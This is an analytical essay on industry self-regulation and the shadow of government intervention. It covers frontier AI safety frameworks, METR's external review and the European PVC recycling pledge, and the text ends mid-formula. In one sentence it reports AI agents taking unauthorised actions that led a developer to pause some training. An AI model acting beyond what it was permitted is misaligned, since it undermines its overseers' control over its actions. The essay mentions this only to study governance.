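# External Independent Oversight and the Shadow of Hierarchy in the Self-Regulation of Technology Firms

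## What self-regulation is and why it does not hold firms to account by itself

Self-regulation means that firms, or associations of firms, write and apply the rules for their own industry without government taking part. Technology companies have long relied on it in areas such as online speech and privacy. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now rely on it for graver risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Several publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company will test its models and what it will do if they become dangerous.

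Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework in September 2023 and called for a new round of tests every three months. A year later the company reviewed its own compliance and found that the latest round had finished three days late, as Anthropic (2026) records in its log of the policy's versions. It judged that this and a few other lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. The lapse was trivial, the reason for the change was sensible, and the company disclosed the episode itself, but the same company also wrote the rule, found the breach, decided how much it mattered and then relaxed the rule.

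Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps most of that arrangement. The chief executive and a designated member of staff make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what the company then builds or releases. The board approves changes to the policy in consultation with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but the policy specifies that this review will not focus on "substantive outcomes".

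### Three kinds of private rule-making

*The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* introduces a collection of studies on European policymaking. In it, the political scientists Héritier and Lehmkuhl define self-regulation as policymaking that goes on independently of intervention by politicians. An example is a voluntary agreement within an industry, perhaps with a private certifier. Their definition leaves room for public bodies outside the legislature, but in technology the rule-makers are usually firms. Anthropic's policy, which the company calls voluntary, fits this definition.

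Regulated self-regulation is private rule-making within a legislative framework. For example, EU law gives people a right to have certain search results about themselves removed and leaves search companies to evaluate the claims. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) cites Google's estimate that its internal panels were evaluating close to 600 claims a day in 2016.

In co-regulation, public bodies and private firms make the rules jointly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this because the European Commission organised the drafting and AI developers took part alongside academics and campaigners.

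The boundaries matter in practice. In September 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The talks followed an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. But brokers obey FINRA because the government has delegated authority to it. A testing body that AI developers set up themselves, and could leave, would lack that authority even if it looked like FINRA.

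### Which part of accountability is missing

Accountability is a relation in which one party has to explain its conduct and another can judge that conduct and impose consequences.

Under its policy, Anthropic promises to explain a good deal. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, disclose each redaction, and give the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. The policy also allows for some outside judgment. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish what they like except confidential details. But a full outside review is mandatory only when the company concludes that a model has crossed a particular threshold and someone in its leadership or the Trust judges the report's redactions significant. In other cases, the Trust can ask for a review.

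The policy gives a reviewer no power to delay a model or penalise the company. It relies on the reviewer's opinion carrying weight with employees and the public. Embarrassment does have some effect, and Clark and Hadfield, who both had ties to OpenAI when they wrote, grant that firms often regulate themselves for political reasons, to ward off a law. But they object that self-regulation is by definition not subject to formal oversight. A firm that checks itself may explain its conduct very well, but it still judges that conduct and chooses any penalty itself. Laws are changing some of this. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents.

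### Why governments leave rules to firms anyway

Governments most commonly let firms regulate themselves because the firms have more expertise. Héritier and Lehmkuhl give the example of plastic and paper recycling in Europe, where officials needed the industry's knowledge to deal adequately with the technical problems. The gap in expertise is wider in AI. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues for regulation, yet it assumes that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. The gap is partly due to money. Clark and Hadfield note that Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the entire budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion.

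Firms can also change their rules faster than any legislature can. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and a detailed technical rule in a statute might have been out of date before it took effect. Wong adds in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that private bodies can work across borders, as Meta's Oversight Board does when it rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. Wong also notes that lawmaking is slow partly because legislators have to hear from many people, which is a reason to value some of the delay.

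Wong gives lawyers and doctors as examples of self-regulation that works. But Clark and Hadfield list bar associations, along with FINRA, among the bodies that regulate under authority from government. The professions' record is therefore much better evidence for private rule-making backed by the state than for private rule-making alone.

### Four weaknesses

Many of the harms from AI fall on people who never bought the product. Schuett and colleagues list personalised phishing, deepfake pornography and, in future, help with biological weapons. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected damage, of which only $5 million would have fallen on the developer. Adopting the safeguard would bring society a net gain of $40 million but leave the developer $5 million worse off. A firm that correctly counts its own costs will therefore provide too little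 safety, even if nobody there is malicious or careless.

Competition makes this worse, because a developer that holds back bears the burden of its restraint while its rivals share the benefit and may take its customers, a problem economists call free-riding. Anthropic warns in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company gives this as its reason for separating what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. It still commits to delaying development as needed while it has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon catch up. A company has an obvious interest in believing that restraint is futile, but firms do sometimes stop without an order. *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (International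 Business Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose to pause some training and evaluations in 2026 after its AI agents took unauthorised actions, and that OpenAI paused some work over cybersecurity risks. However, a short pause in part of a company's work does far less harm to its business than falling a generation behind.

Firms can also easily take back their promises. Anthropic had pledged to stop training a model past a certain level of capability unless it could be certain of safety, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy may well be better, and rules in a field that moves this fast need to be revisable, as laws are. But a company that decides for itself when to revise its promises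 can drop one when it becomes burdensome, which leaves outsiders little to rely on in the situation for which they wanted the promise.

Finally, the public lacks the information to check firms' assessments of themselves. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for when AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically, defined mainly as a doubling in the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two normally would. In autumn 2026 the company gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a private version of its risk report and a large amount of internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, by METR's calculation,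 the private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97, just short of a doubling, and that most of the researchers concerned, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed.

Outsiders could read these conclusions but could not trace them back to the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. That is a respectable reason, and METR remained free to publish its overall view of the risk and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. Five days later, in a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which models, or how much acceleration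 the company expects from them.

### Principals and agents

Political scientists describe this as a problem between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Héritier and Lehmkuhl treat government as the principal and industry as the agent, even where government has signed no agreement and merely tolerates the industry's own rules. The problem arises because the agent knows things the principal does not.

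Before the work begins, the principal may be unable to tell a careful firm from a careless one and so may entrust the rules to the wrong one, a problem known as adverse selection. A careless developer can easily sign a pledge to test for dangerous capabilities, so a government learns little from the signature about whether the developer means it. Once the work is under way, an agent whom nobody watches can save itself effort to the principal's detriment, which is moral hazard. A developer that signed sincerely may still cut its tests short when a launch is running late. Héritier and Lehmkuhl also hypothesize that the principal has less control when the technology is more complex, which would make AI close to the worst case.

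### The argument that markets are enough

Not everyone accepts that these weaknesses justify government intervention. In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) draws on the economist Harold Demsetz, who complained in 1969 that policy analysts call for government to step in whenever real markets fall short of an ideal. Zhang finds the same mistake in proposals for licensing and auditing AI. Their proponents show that companies chase profit, but not that a real government, short of expertise and slow to react, would do better. They also tend to forget that rules can do harm, as with a Chinese measure whose zero-risk standard pushes chatbots to refuse too many requests. Demsetz treated even moral hazard as an ordinary cost, which may sometimes be lower than the cost of removing it.

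Zhang's positive claim is more modest than the title suggests. Zhang writes that self-regulation "sometimes proves effective", especially when users can see the improvement and it matches what the public expects, and that companies under enough market pressure will voluntarily keep making their systems less risky. The essay does not examine a case in which a developer reduced a danger to outsiders because its customers demanded it.

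The claim covers the risks that safety frameworks address only if buyers can tell a safer model from a more dangerous one. The people in danger must also be the buyers themselves, or be able to make the developer pay for the damage. There must be a safer rival to switch to, and the loss of customers must hurt the developer before the harm becomes irreversible. A chatbot that invents facts meets these conditions fairly well, because users notice, complain and go elsewhere. A model that helps a stranger make a pathogen fails nearly all of them. Ordinary customers cannot judge how dangerous a model is when even METR, with specialist staff and months of internal data, could not say with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed the limit it set for itself.

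Zhang is still right that anyone who proposes a regulator should compare a real regulator with a real market. People who trust the market should make the same comparison, because a market with perfectly informed customers is as unrealistic as a perfect regulator.

### Two remedies

One remedy is a check by an outside auditor, evaluator or inspector whom the firm does not control and who can see information that the public cannot. The other is a credible threat of public sanction, from a government able and willing to pass laws, impose fines or ban activities if the firms' own rules fail. Héritier and her colleagues call the prospect of such intervention "the shadow of hierarchy", and found that it affects both whether industries make promises and whether they keep them.

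If an outside reviewer cannot impose sanctions, the firm still makes the final decision. METR reached a less comfortable conclusion than Anthropic's public report had, but Anthropic's policy gave METR no way to make the company act on it. A review invited by one developer also does not constrain rivals. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Outside assessment can also have its own flaws. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

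Sanctions also need an independent check on the firm to be effective. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether a developer that sees signs of trouble will hold the model back, by choice or under compulsion. A government could compel a developer to do this, but without someone independent to examine the tests, it would have to take the developer's word for whether anything looked wrong.

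## Héritier's shadow of hierarchy: the concept and the study behind it

The phrase "shadow of hierarchy" comes from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who studied how people reach agreements when none of them can give the others orders. In *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen*, Scharpf (1993) asked why the modern world contains more coordination than communities, markets and hierarchies can account for. Negotiation explains part of this, and it often works because someone outside the negotiation could impose a decision. Kazama, a Japanese political scientist, describes the shadow of hierarchy as Scharpf's condition for negotiators to coordinate themselves effectively.

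Suppose two divisions of a ministry disagree about which of them should pay for a flood barrier, and their minister could settle the matter but would rather not. If the minister had no such power, the division that cared less about floods could hold out indefinitely. Because the minister might step in, and might know less about flood barriers than either division, both have a reason to reach a settlement they can accept, even if the minister says nothing. *Governance with/out Government* (Börzel, 2010) reports that Scharpf thought hierarchy superior in principle to other forms of governing because it can resolve disputes over who bears the costs. Scharpf also accepted that the conditions it needs to work well are seldom all present.

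By the time Héritier took up the idea, political scientists were arguing about whether the state still mattered much. Kazama recounts that some believed self-organising networks were hollowing out the state, while others found that governments were using these networks for their own ends. Scharpf's phrase helped those who thought the state still mattered, since a government could be the reason an industry made its own rules even if it took no part in making them.

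### Threats, inducements and weaker links

Héritier and Lehmkuhl took an idea about negotiators who answer to a superior and applied it to industries subject to a legislature. By hierarchy they mean the decisions of legislatures and executives, and the shadow can be a threat or an inducement. Lawmakers threaten an industry when they signal that they will pass a law it dislikes unless it changes its conduct. A minister can quickly overrule two divisions that disagree, but a law needs a majority and often takes years. Firms therefore respond to a threat of legislation according to how likely they think lawmakers are to carry it out, and in what form.

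Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe several links between government and industry besides threats. At the mild end of their scale, a government only makes private rule-making easier, as the European Commission did for networks of energy regulators and companies by acting as their secretariat and paying travel expenses. A government can also approve rules that private bodies have written, as happened with European accounting standards, or lend its own authority to them. Further along, it offers rewards and penalties, or prescribes the procedure and who must take part. It can monitor the results loosely or strictly. At the far end, it imposes norms directly and punishes firms that do not comply. Governments also choose when to act. They can prompt self-regulation, accompany it, join in regularly, or announce that they will intervene only if it fails.

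This breadth makes the concept useful for description but hard to test. If threats and rewards both count, and threats can be unspoken, an observer can find some shadow over almost any industry in a functioning state. Börzel, who accepts the theory, writes that business in a modern state almost always negotiates under one. To test the theory, researchers have to compare industries under stronger and weaker shadows, or follow one industry as the shadow lifts.

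### The comparison of PVC and paper

Héritier and Sandra Eckert attempted this in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), an article in the collection that Héritier and Lehmkuhl introduced. They drew on 46 interviews and examined six cases, covering the paper and PVC industries at the European Union level, in Germany and in the United Kingdom. PVC is a plastic common in window frames, pipes and cables, and manufacturers had long stabilised it with lead and cadmium.

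Their explanation assumes that an industry most prefers no regulation at all, followed by self-regulation, then legislation, and finally co-regulation. An industry with these preferences will not regulate itself if government leaves it alone. If government threatens legislation, however, doing nothing risks leading to a law, and self-regulation becomes attractive as a way to avoid one.

The same ranking implies that doing nothing becomes attractive again once lawmakers have accepted a pledge and turned to other matters, because the risk of a law shrinks. The industry can then start late or spend little without renouncing its promise. A threat strong enough to make the industry sign a pledge may therefore be too weak, five years later, to make it carry the pledge out.

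Co-regulation's last place in the ranking looks odd, since it lets firms help write the rules and legislation does not. The argument doesn't depend on that placement, however. It requires only that an industry prefer its own rules to a law. Industries don't always have that preference, because a law also binds a firm's rivals. Börzel describes multinational companies that lobby governments for stricter standards to keep competitors out. Such firms have little reason to fear legislation. The ranking fits best where an industry's members expect a law to burden all of them more than it burdens anyone else.

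### What produced the promises

Héritier and Lehmkuhl report that the plastics industry made its promise because it faced new legislation, and the paper industry because it faced a tightening of legislation. The PVC pledge was the more elaborate of the two. In March 2000, four European associations representing the makers of PVC resin, additives and finished products signed a ten-year programme in which they promised to halve the use of lead stabilisers, phase out cadmium stabilisers and recycle much more old PVC. They later reported the results in Vinyl 2010's *The European PVC Industry's Sustainable Development Programme* (2011).

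Environmental campaigners also put pressure on the PVC industry, the only one of the two where their pressure mattered. The British PVC industry was an exception to the pattern of a threat followed by a pledge. This exception is useful because a company that sells to the public may fear a campaign as much as a bill. It also makes the wider PVC case harder to interpret. When campaigners and lawmakers press an industry at the same time, interviews can show which pressure participants remember as decisive, but not what would have happened without one of them.

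Disagreement within the Commission also weakened the threat. Its environment department would have preferred a law, while its enterprise department favoured self-regulation by industry. Héritier and Lehmkuhl treat the two departments as separate principals with one agent, and conclude that the split made the threat less credible. An industry association that knows one department will argue against a law can reasonably expect the law to be late, mild or never written. Their collection supports the more general point that conflict among principals weakens their control.

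Both departments wanted less PVC waste but disagreed about how to achieve it. An industry can therefore benefit from a split even when no official shares its goal. It only needs some officials who sincerely believe that a voluntary programme will work better.

Government also made little use of rewards. The Commission did not officially recognize the industry's voluntary standards, though Héritier and Lehmkuhl note that recognition might have served as an incentive. The PVC and paper cases therefore provide evidence about threats but little about the effect of rewards.

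### Keeping promises under weak supervision

PVC recycling started slowly. The industry had promised to recycle 200,000 tonnes in the year 2010, on top of the amount it recycled in 1999 and anything EU waste laws required. Héritier and Eckert found that in 2005, halfway through the programme, it recycled only 38,800 tonnes. In 2006 it recycled 83,000.

The paper industry had promised a recycling rate of 56% and met the target on time, although government supervised it no more closely than it supervised the PVC industry. According to Héritier and Eckert, the difference was that recycling paper was profitable. Mills wanted the used paper, so the firms had a commercial reason to keep their promise. The PVC industry had no comparable incentive, and the lack of control visibly affected its performance.

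A principal can supervise an agent by constantly inspecting its conduct, which political scientists call police-patrol oversight, or by waiting for others to report a failure, which they call fire-alarm oversight. Fire-alarm oversight is cheap for governments because campaigners, journalists, customers and rival firms do the watching at their own expense.

The shadow of hierarchy works only while somebody is monitoring the industry and somebody else will respond. In the PVC case, the campaigners left once the industry had signed. This is understandable, because a campaign about the tonnage of window frames recycled in year six does not attract supporters the way a campaign against a plastic does. But their departure left the programme without the people most willing to complain about it. Héritier and Lehmkuhl conclude that implementing self-regulation requires at least a weak shadow of hierarchy,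 and that monitoring by campaigners alone is not enough.

European competition policy, another case in their collection, has a stronger design. The Commission enlisted private parties to help detect violations, so more people could report them. It also made national authorities and courts responsible for enforcement, which meant that complaints went to bodies with the power to act on them.

### The PVC programme after the study closed

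The study ended while PVC recycling was still growing quickly. MHW Magazine's *Vinyl 2010 doubles PVC recycling for second year* reported the 2006 figure and noted that the volume had more than doubled in each of the past two years, which puts the 2004 figure below 20,000 tonnes. Plastech's *Recycling of PVC reaches 150 000 tonnes a year* gave 149,500 tonnes for 2007, and EUWID's *Vinyl 2010 raised recycled volumes of waste post-consumer PVC to 260,000 tonnes* (2011) gave 190,000 for 2009. According to its own final report, the industry recycled 260,842 tonnes in 2010. That was an increase of 220,000 tonnes over 1999, a tenth more than its target.

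The figures come from the industry, though the accountants KPMG audited the tonnages and the inspection company SGS reviewed the report. The increase of 220,000 tonnes implies that Europe recycled about 41,000 tonnes in 1999, more than the 38,800 reported for 2005. The early figures probably covered only recycling that the programme itself had organised. That would make the start look somewhat slower than it was, but the industry met its target even if the 1999 volume is subtracted.

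This weakens the contrast between the two industries. In 2006 one could fairly say that the paper industry had kept its promise, that the PVC industry was failing to, and that the lack of a shadow of hierarchy explained the failure. By 2010 both had met their recycling targets under what Héritier and Lehmkuhl call a lack of hierarchical control. Héritier and Lehmkuhl defined performance to include decisions and the first measures taken to implement them, but not long-term effects. A study using that definition can fairly end after five or six years, but it will tend to count slow programmes as failures.

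The rest of the PVC programme suggests another reason for the slow start. Use of cadmium stabilisers ended in the fifteen older member states by 2001. The industry halved its use of lead stabilisers in 2008, two years early, and had cut it by about 76% by 2010. The industry made all these promises under the same threat, and the supervision that followed was equally weak, so the shadow of hierarchy cannot explain why some ran early and recycling ran late. The number of firms involved explains more. Eleven companies sold over 98% of Europe's stabilisers and could agree among themselves to change the formula. Recycling depended on about 21,000 businesses that turn PVC into products, many of them small, and on collection systems in a dozen or more countries. Many of those businesses could leave the expense to others. In 2010 the fund that collected their contributions raised €780,000, while the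 programme spent €6.64 million. The fund published the names of the firms that had paid.

The PVC industry also had some supervision, from a Monitoring Committee that began work in 2003. At the end of 2010 it had twelve members: five from the industry, two from the Commission (one from each of the departments that had disagreed), two members of the European Parliament, a trade unionist, a consumer representative and a professor, who chaired it. No environmental group had a seat. The committee met twice a year, published its minutes and gave advice, but it could not impose penalties.

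On Héritier and Lehmkuhl's scale this is loose monitoring, which is well short of control but more than none. Its chairman wrote that reaching the recycling target had been "vital for the credibility of the Voluntary Commitment". An industry that expects to make further pledges to officials who could still propose a law has good reason to care about credibility. The outcome is therefore compatible with the view that a weak shadow is enough, but much harder to reconcile with Héritier and Lehmkuhl's stronger claim that the plastics programme lacked efficacy because there was no shadow over its implementation.

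Vinyl 2010's general manager claimed that the voluntary approach could reach important targets "much quicker than through traditional legislation". Nobody knows what a law would have achieved, and the Commission's environment department might well have asked for more than 200,000 tonnes. Europe consumed about 5.4 million tonnes of PVC in 2010. Annual waste is far smaller, because pipes and window frames last for decades, but the comparison is a reminder that an industry can meet a voluntary target because the target was low.

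The successor programme, VinylPlus (2011), repeated the pattern on a larger scale. It pledged to recycle 800,000 tonnes of PVC a year by 2020 and later reported 771,313 tonnes for 2019. These figures may not be comparable with the old ones. The earlier pledge was for post-consumer waste, but the new target did not specify this, and the industry announced it before settling the exact definitions.

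### Starting self-regulation and keeping it going

Héritier and Eckert make two claims, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other. The first is that a threat of legislation makes an industry willing to regulate itself. The second is that the industry will carry out its promises only if the threat persists, if someone monitors it and can impose sanctions, or if the market rewards it for doing so.

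The claim about willingness is better supported. In both industries the threat came before the pledge, the claim fits a plausible account of what firms want, and the later tonnages do not affect it. Its weakness is the small number of cases. The six cases are not fully independent, because the German and British firms belonged to the same European associations that signed the European pledges, and Héritier and Lehmkuhl observe that the national level was not an important factor in the outcome. In effect the study compares two industries, and one of its six cases is an exception. The study also lacks an industry that faced no threat, which would have shown how often firms make pledges anyway. Later statistical studies, which follow many more firms, can address that gap.

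The claim about implementation rested largely on PVC's poor results up to 2006, and it lost much of that support by 2010. Other studies in the collection give the claim some support. The Commission set up a forum in Florence where regulators and energy companies worked out rules for the electricity market. It kept up its threat to legislate throughout and used it to break deadlocks. The forum produced workable guidelines but did less well at deciding who should lose money, the kind of dispute Scharpf thought hierarchy was best suited to settle.

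The European social dialogue, in which employers' associations and trade unions negotiate agreements on working conditions, benefited little from a nominally strong shadow of hierarchy. The Commission could propose its own law if the two sides failed to agree, and it could refuse to endorse a bad agreement. It was reluctant to do either because overriding the two sides would have undermined the dialogue it was trying to build. Stijn Smismans, who wrote the study, judged that the result was not very effective governance in the absence of government. A government may be unwilling to carry out a threat even when it is able to, and the negotiating parties can usually tell.

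Competition policy is a counter-example. Dirk Lehmkuhl found that the Commission, here an agent of the member states, had become more effective while trying to escape their control. The shadow of hierarchy did not cause the improvement. An agent with its own reasons to perform well may need little threatening, just as paper mills did not need a law to make them want waste paper.

Together, the cases support a narrower claim than the one about sustained threats: supervision matters most where keeping the promise costs money, many firms must contribute, and nobody outside would notice a shortfall. PVC recycling met all three conditions in 2005 and still recovered, though slowly and with an advisory committee observing. The five-year delay did limited damage because old window frames can be recycled later. The same delay would do more damage if the harm could not be undone.

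### Governments too weak to threaten

Börzel explains that the theory implies opposite incentives for firms and governments. As a government's power to impose a decision grows, firms become more willing to cooperate, but the government becomes less willing. Sharing decisions with firms reduces a government's autonomy, and one that can easily legislate has little reason to accept this. Cooperation is therefore most likely under what Börzel calls "a medium shadow of hierarchy", where the government is strong enough to worry firms but weak enough to want their help.

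A weak government needs private help most, because it cannot provide clean water or public health by itself, but firms have nothing to fear from refusing. It may also avoid cooperation for fear that richer and better-informed companies will capture it and use public policy for their own ends. Paradoxically, self-regulation under government supervision is therefore most likely in prosperous democracies, which could manage without it.

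In *Governance without a state*, Börzel and Risse (2010) argue that scholars have overlooked substitutes for a state's threat. The paper describes four, which also depend on a shadow of some kind.

Fear that a public service will not be provided at all can lead a company to provide it. Multinational firms in South Africa invested heavily in fighting HIV/AIDS because the government was not doing enough and their workers were falling ill. But these firms could limit prevention and treatment to employees and their families, and a firm has no such motive when the harm falls on people unconnected to it.

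A foreign government or an international organisation can supply the threat instead, for example when a mining company answers to the laws of the country where it has its headquarters. Consumers can also supply it through the market if campaigners shame a company with a valuable brand. A company's peers can also put pressure on it. South African mining companies watched one another because a scandal at one could bring down share prices across the sector.

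These substitutes depend on the state more than they appear to. A foreign government's threat requires a strong state somewhere, and Börzel concedes that market pressure often depends on rules and on consumers in well-governed countries. The substitutes can also weaken one another. If foreign donors turn local associations into contractors for their own programmes, the community becomes less able to enforce its standards. In *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, Börzel (2012) argued that states contribute more to governance than just the threat of regulation. Börzel and Risse (2021), in *Effective Governance Under Anarchy*, had by then moved some way from the theory that actors behave well chiefly to avoid a worse outcome. They put more weight on fair and transparent institutions, governors whom people accept as legitimate, and trust among citizens.

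Börzel wrote about countries where the state is generally weak, but a wealthy state can also be weak in a single field. Börzel warns that a government that delegates a task because it lacks the expertise may, for the same reason, be unable to take the task back if the private arrangement fails. It may not even be able to judge which policy would serve the public. Governments dealing with AI developers are in much the same position, since they can threaten to legislate but would need the developers' help to write the law.

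### Answering to elected bodies

An industry programme can meet its targets even if voters had no say in setting them. A few years after their first collection, Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2011), in *Governing in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, considered how such arrangements evolve, whether they work, and how they affect democratic accountability. Héritier (2011), in *New Modes of Governance and Democratic Accountability*, identified three ways to subject them to democratic control: through parliament, the involvement of many affected groups, and the public sphere and civil society.

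The PVC programme had a little of each. Two members of the European Parliament sat on its Monitoring Committee, unions and consumers each had one representative, and anyone could read the minutes. But the members of parliament could only advise, and the environmental groups, the industry's main critics, were not on the committee and had ended their campaign.

In European securities regulation, the Commission and committees of experts were to fill in the details of legislation. Parliament worried about losing influence and secured stronger control by insisting on a sunset clause, which put a time limit on the Commission's powers and let Parliament regularly review their renewal. The PVC programme also ended after ten years, and its own board and the four associations behind it then decided that another voluntary programme should follow.

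## How a threat of legislation changes what a firm does, and the case against it

Héritier and Eckert used interviews to find out why industries made promises when a law seemed likely. Economists and legal scholars have instead asked what a firm that cared only about its own costs would do if a legislator threatened to regulate it. This approach leaves out conscience and habit, among other things, but it shows how strong a threat has to be to work and why a firm may not keep its promise once the threat is gone.

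### When a threat changes the firm's choice

Halfteck (2006) points out in *Legislative Threats* that a threat of legislation carries an implicit promise to drop the law if the threatened firm, industry or university obeys. Some threats are explicit. At a 2017 hearing on disinformation, Senator Dianne Feinstein told internet companies to "do something about it, or we will" (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026, *Ruling by bullying*). Others are implicit, and firms sometimes anticipate them and act before any legislator has spoken.

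For a threat of legislation to work, the firm must first believe that the legislator means it. Halfteck considers three things that can make a threat believable: a prior commitment, a reputation, and emotion. A senator who has promised voters a bill would be embarrassed to drop it, and one who carried out the last threat will probably carry out the next. An angry legislator may press on with a bill that a calculating one would abandon. The firm must also think that the bill has a reasonable chance of passing.

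The firm must also believe that making concessions will prevent legislation. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, moved its American users' data to servers in the United States to calm fears about its links to the Chinese government, but Congress still passed a law against the company in 2024. If firms expect a law whatever they do, they have no reason to make concessions to avoid it.

Suppose a law would cost a firm $100 million and has a 50% chance of passing. If the firm does nothing, its expected cost is $50 million. Regulating itself would cost $30 million and would satisfy enough legislators to cut the chance of a law to 10%. The remaining risk would then add an expected $10 million, for a total of $40 million. This is less than the expected cost of doing nothing, so the firm regulates itself.

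Suppose the law starts with only a 0.3 chance of passing. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of 30, while self-regulation still has an expected cost of 40, so the firm does nothing. The firm will regulate itself only if the reduction in the law's probability, multiplied by the law's cost, exceeds the cost of self-regulation. If self-regulation leaves a 0.1 chance of a law, the initial chance must be above 0.4 for the firm to act. Below that point, a slightly stronger threat has no effect. An industry might therefore ignore a bill with a moderate chance of passing but respond to one that is only slightly more likely to pass.

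Legislators cannot always strengthen a threat by making the bill harsher, because firms fight harder against a costlier law. If doubling the law's cost to a firm from 100 to 200 provoked enough lobbying to cut its chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.2, the firm's expected cost of doing nothing would fall from 50 to 40.

### Who gains when a promise replaces a law

Economists developed most of the formal models to study pollution. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) model a regulator and a polluter who bargain knowing that the legislature may impose a law if they fail to agree. With a single firm, they find that there is always an agreement that makes both sides better off. Part of the gain arises because an agreement can let the firm choose the cheapest way to cut pollution. A more likely law generally leads to a stricter agreement. If the law is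 likely enough, the agreement can cut pollution to the level that would be best for society, though they do not find that it must.

An agreement can make both sides better off and still give the public less than the law would have, because the regulator is comparing the agreement with a law that might never pass. In the invented example, suppose the law would prevent 200 of harm to the public and self-regulation would prevent 80. If the firm does nothing, the law has a 50% chance of passing, so the expected harm prevented is 100. If the firm regulates itself, that chance falls to 10%, and the expected harm prevented is 92 (90% of 80 plus 10% of 200). The public therefore loses 8, while the firm gains 10.

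If self-regulation had prevented 100 of harm, the public would have expected 110 and gained as well. The firm would make the same choice either way, because it does not take harm to the public into account. Legislators, however, decide how far a promise reduces the chance of a law, and they can refuse to settle for a weak promise.

Segerson and Miceli take the probability of a law as given. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's 2000 model tries to explain where the political pressure comes from. As Glachant (2004) describes it in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, polluters and consumers compete to influence the legislature, and consumers must bear a cost to take part. Firms can pre-empt a law by cleaning up enough that consumers no longer find it worthwhile to take part. If organising costs so much that consumers would have stayed out anyway, firms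 have no reason to act. The model therefore predicts little self-regulation where the victims are scattered or do not know they are at risk.

Pre-emption can benefit society in this model because nobody has to spend money on the political contest, as Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) point out in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*. But consumers may accept the firms' offer partly because fighting for a better one is expensive, and they could hold out for more if political organisation were cheaper.

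Suijs and Wielhouwer's model concerns financial information. Two firms compete for an investor's money, and each decides how accurate its reports will be. A regulator can impose a disclosure standard, but doing so is costly. When the investments are risky, the firms disclose just enough that imposing the standard isn't worth the cost. The cheaper regulation is, the more they have to disclose to prevent it, so a government that can regulate cheaply gets more disclosure from firms even if it never regulates. When the investments are less risky, one firm may disclose everything while the other discloses little. Investors can then do better under the threat of a standard than under the standard itself, because they get the information without the cost of regulation.

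Firms can also misjudge how much they must do to avoid regulation. In the early 1990s, American companies disclosed more about their environmental liabilities because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, was threatening to act. The improvement was not enough, and additional regulation followed in 1996.

### After legislators shelve the bill

The firm in the invented example has made its promise, and legislators have turned to other matters. A few years later, keeping the promise costs another 20. If outsiders notice a breach, the chance of a law rises by 0.4. The law would cost the firm 100, so the expected penalty for a noticed breach is 40. If outsiders notice a quarter of breaches, the expected penalty for a breach is 10, which is less than the 20 the firm would save, so it breaks the promise. If they notice three quarters, the expected penalty is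 30, and the firm keeps the promise.

A firm's expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the strength of the threat of legislation, so it is zero if either is zero. When campaigners left the PVC programme, detection became less likely, which weakened the threat's effect even if officials remained just as willing to legislate.

The multiplication also suggests that it is usually better to strengthen whichever is weaker, detection or the threat. With detection at 0.25 and the threat at 0.4, raising detection by 0.1 adds 4 to the expected penalty, whereas raising the threat by 0.1 adds 2.5.

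Delay weakens the penalty further. Glachant assumes that the agreement is not legally binding, as almost none are, so a regulator can punish a breach only by going back to the legislature. The polluter then keeps its promise only if

C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)].

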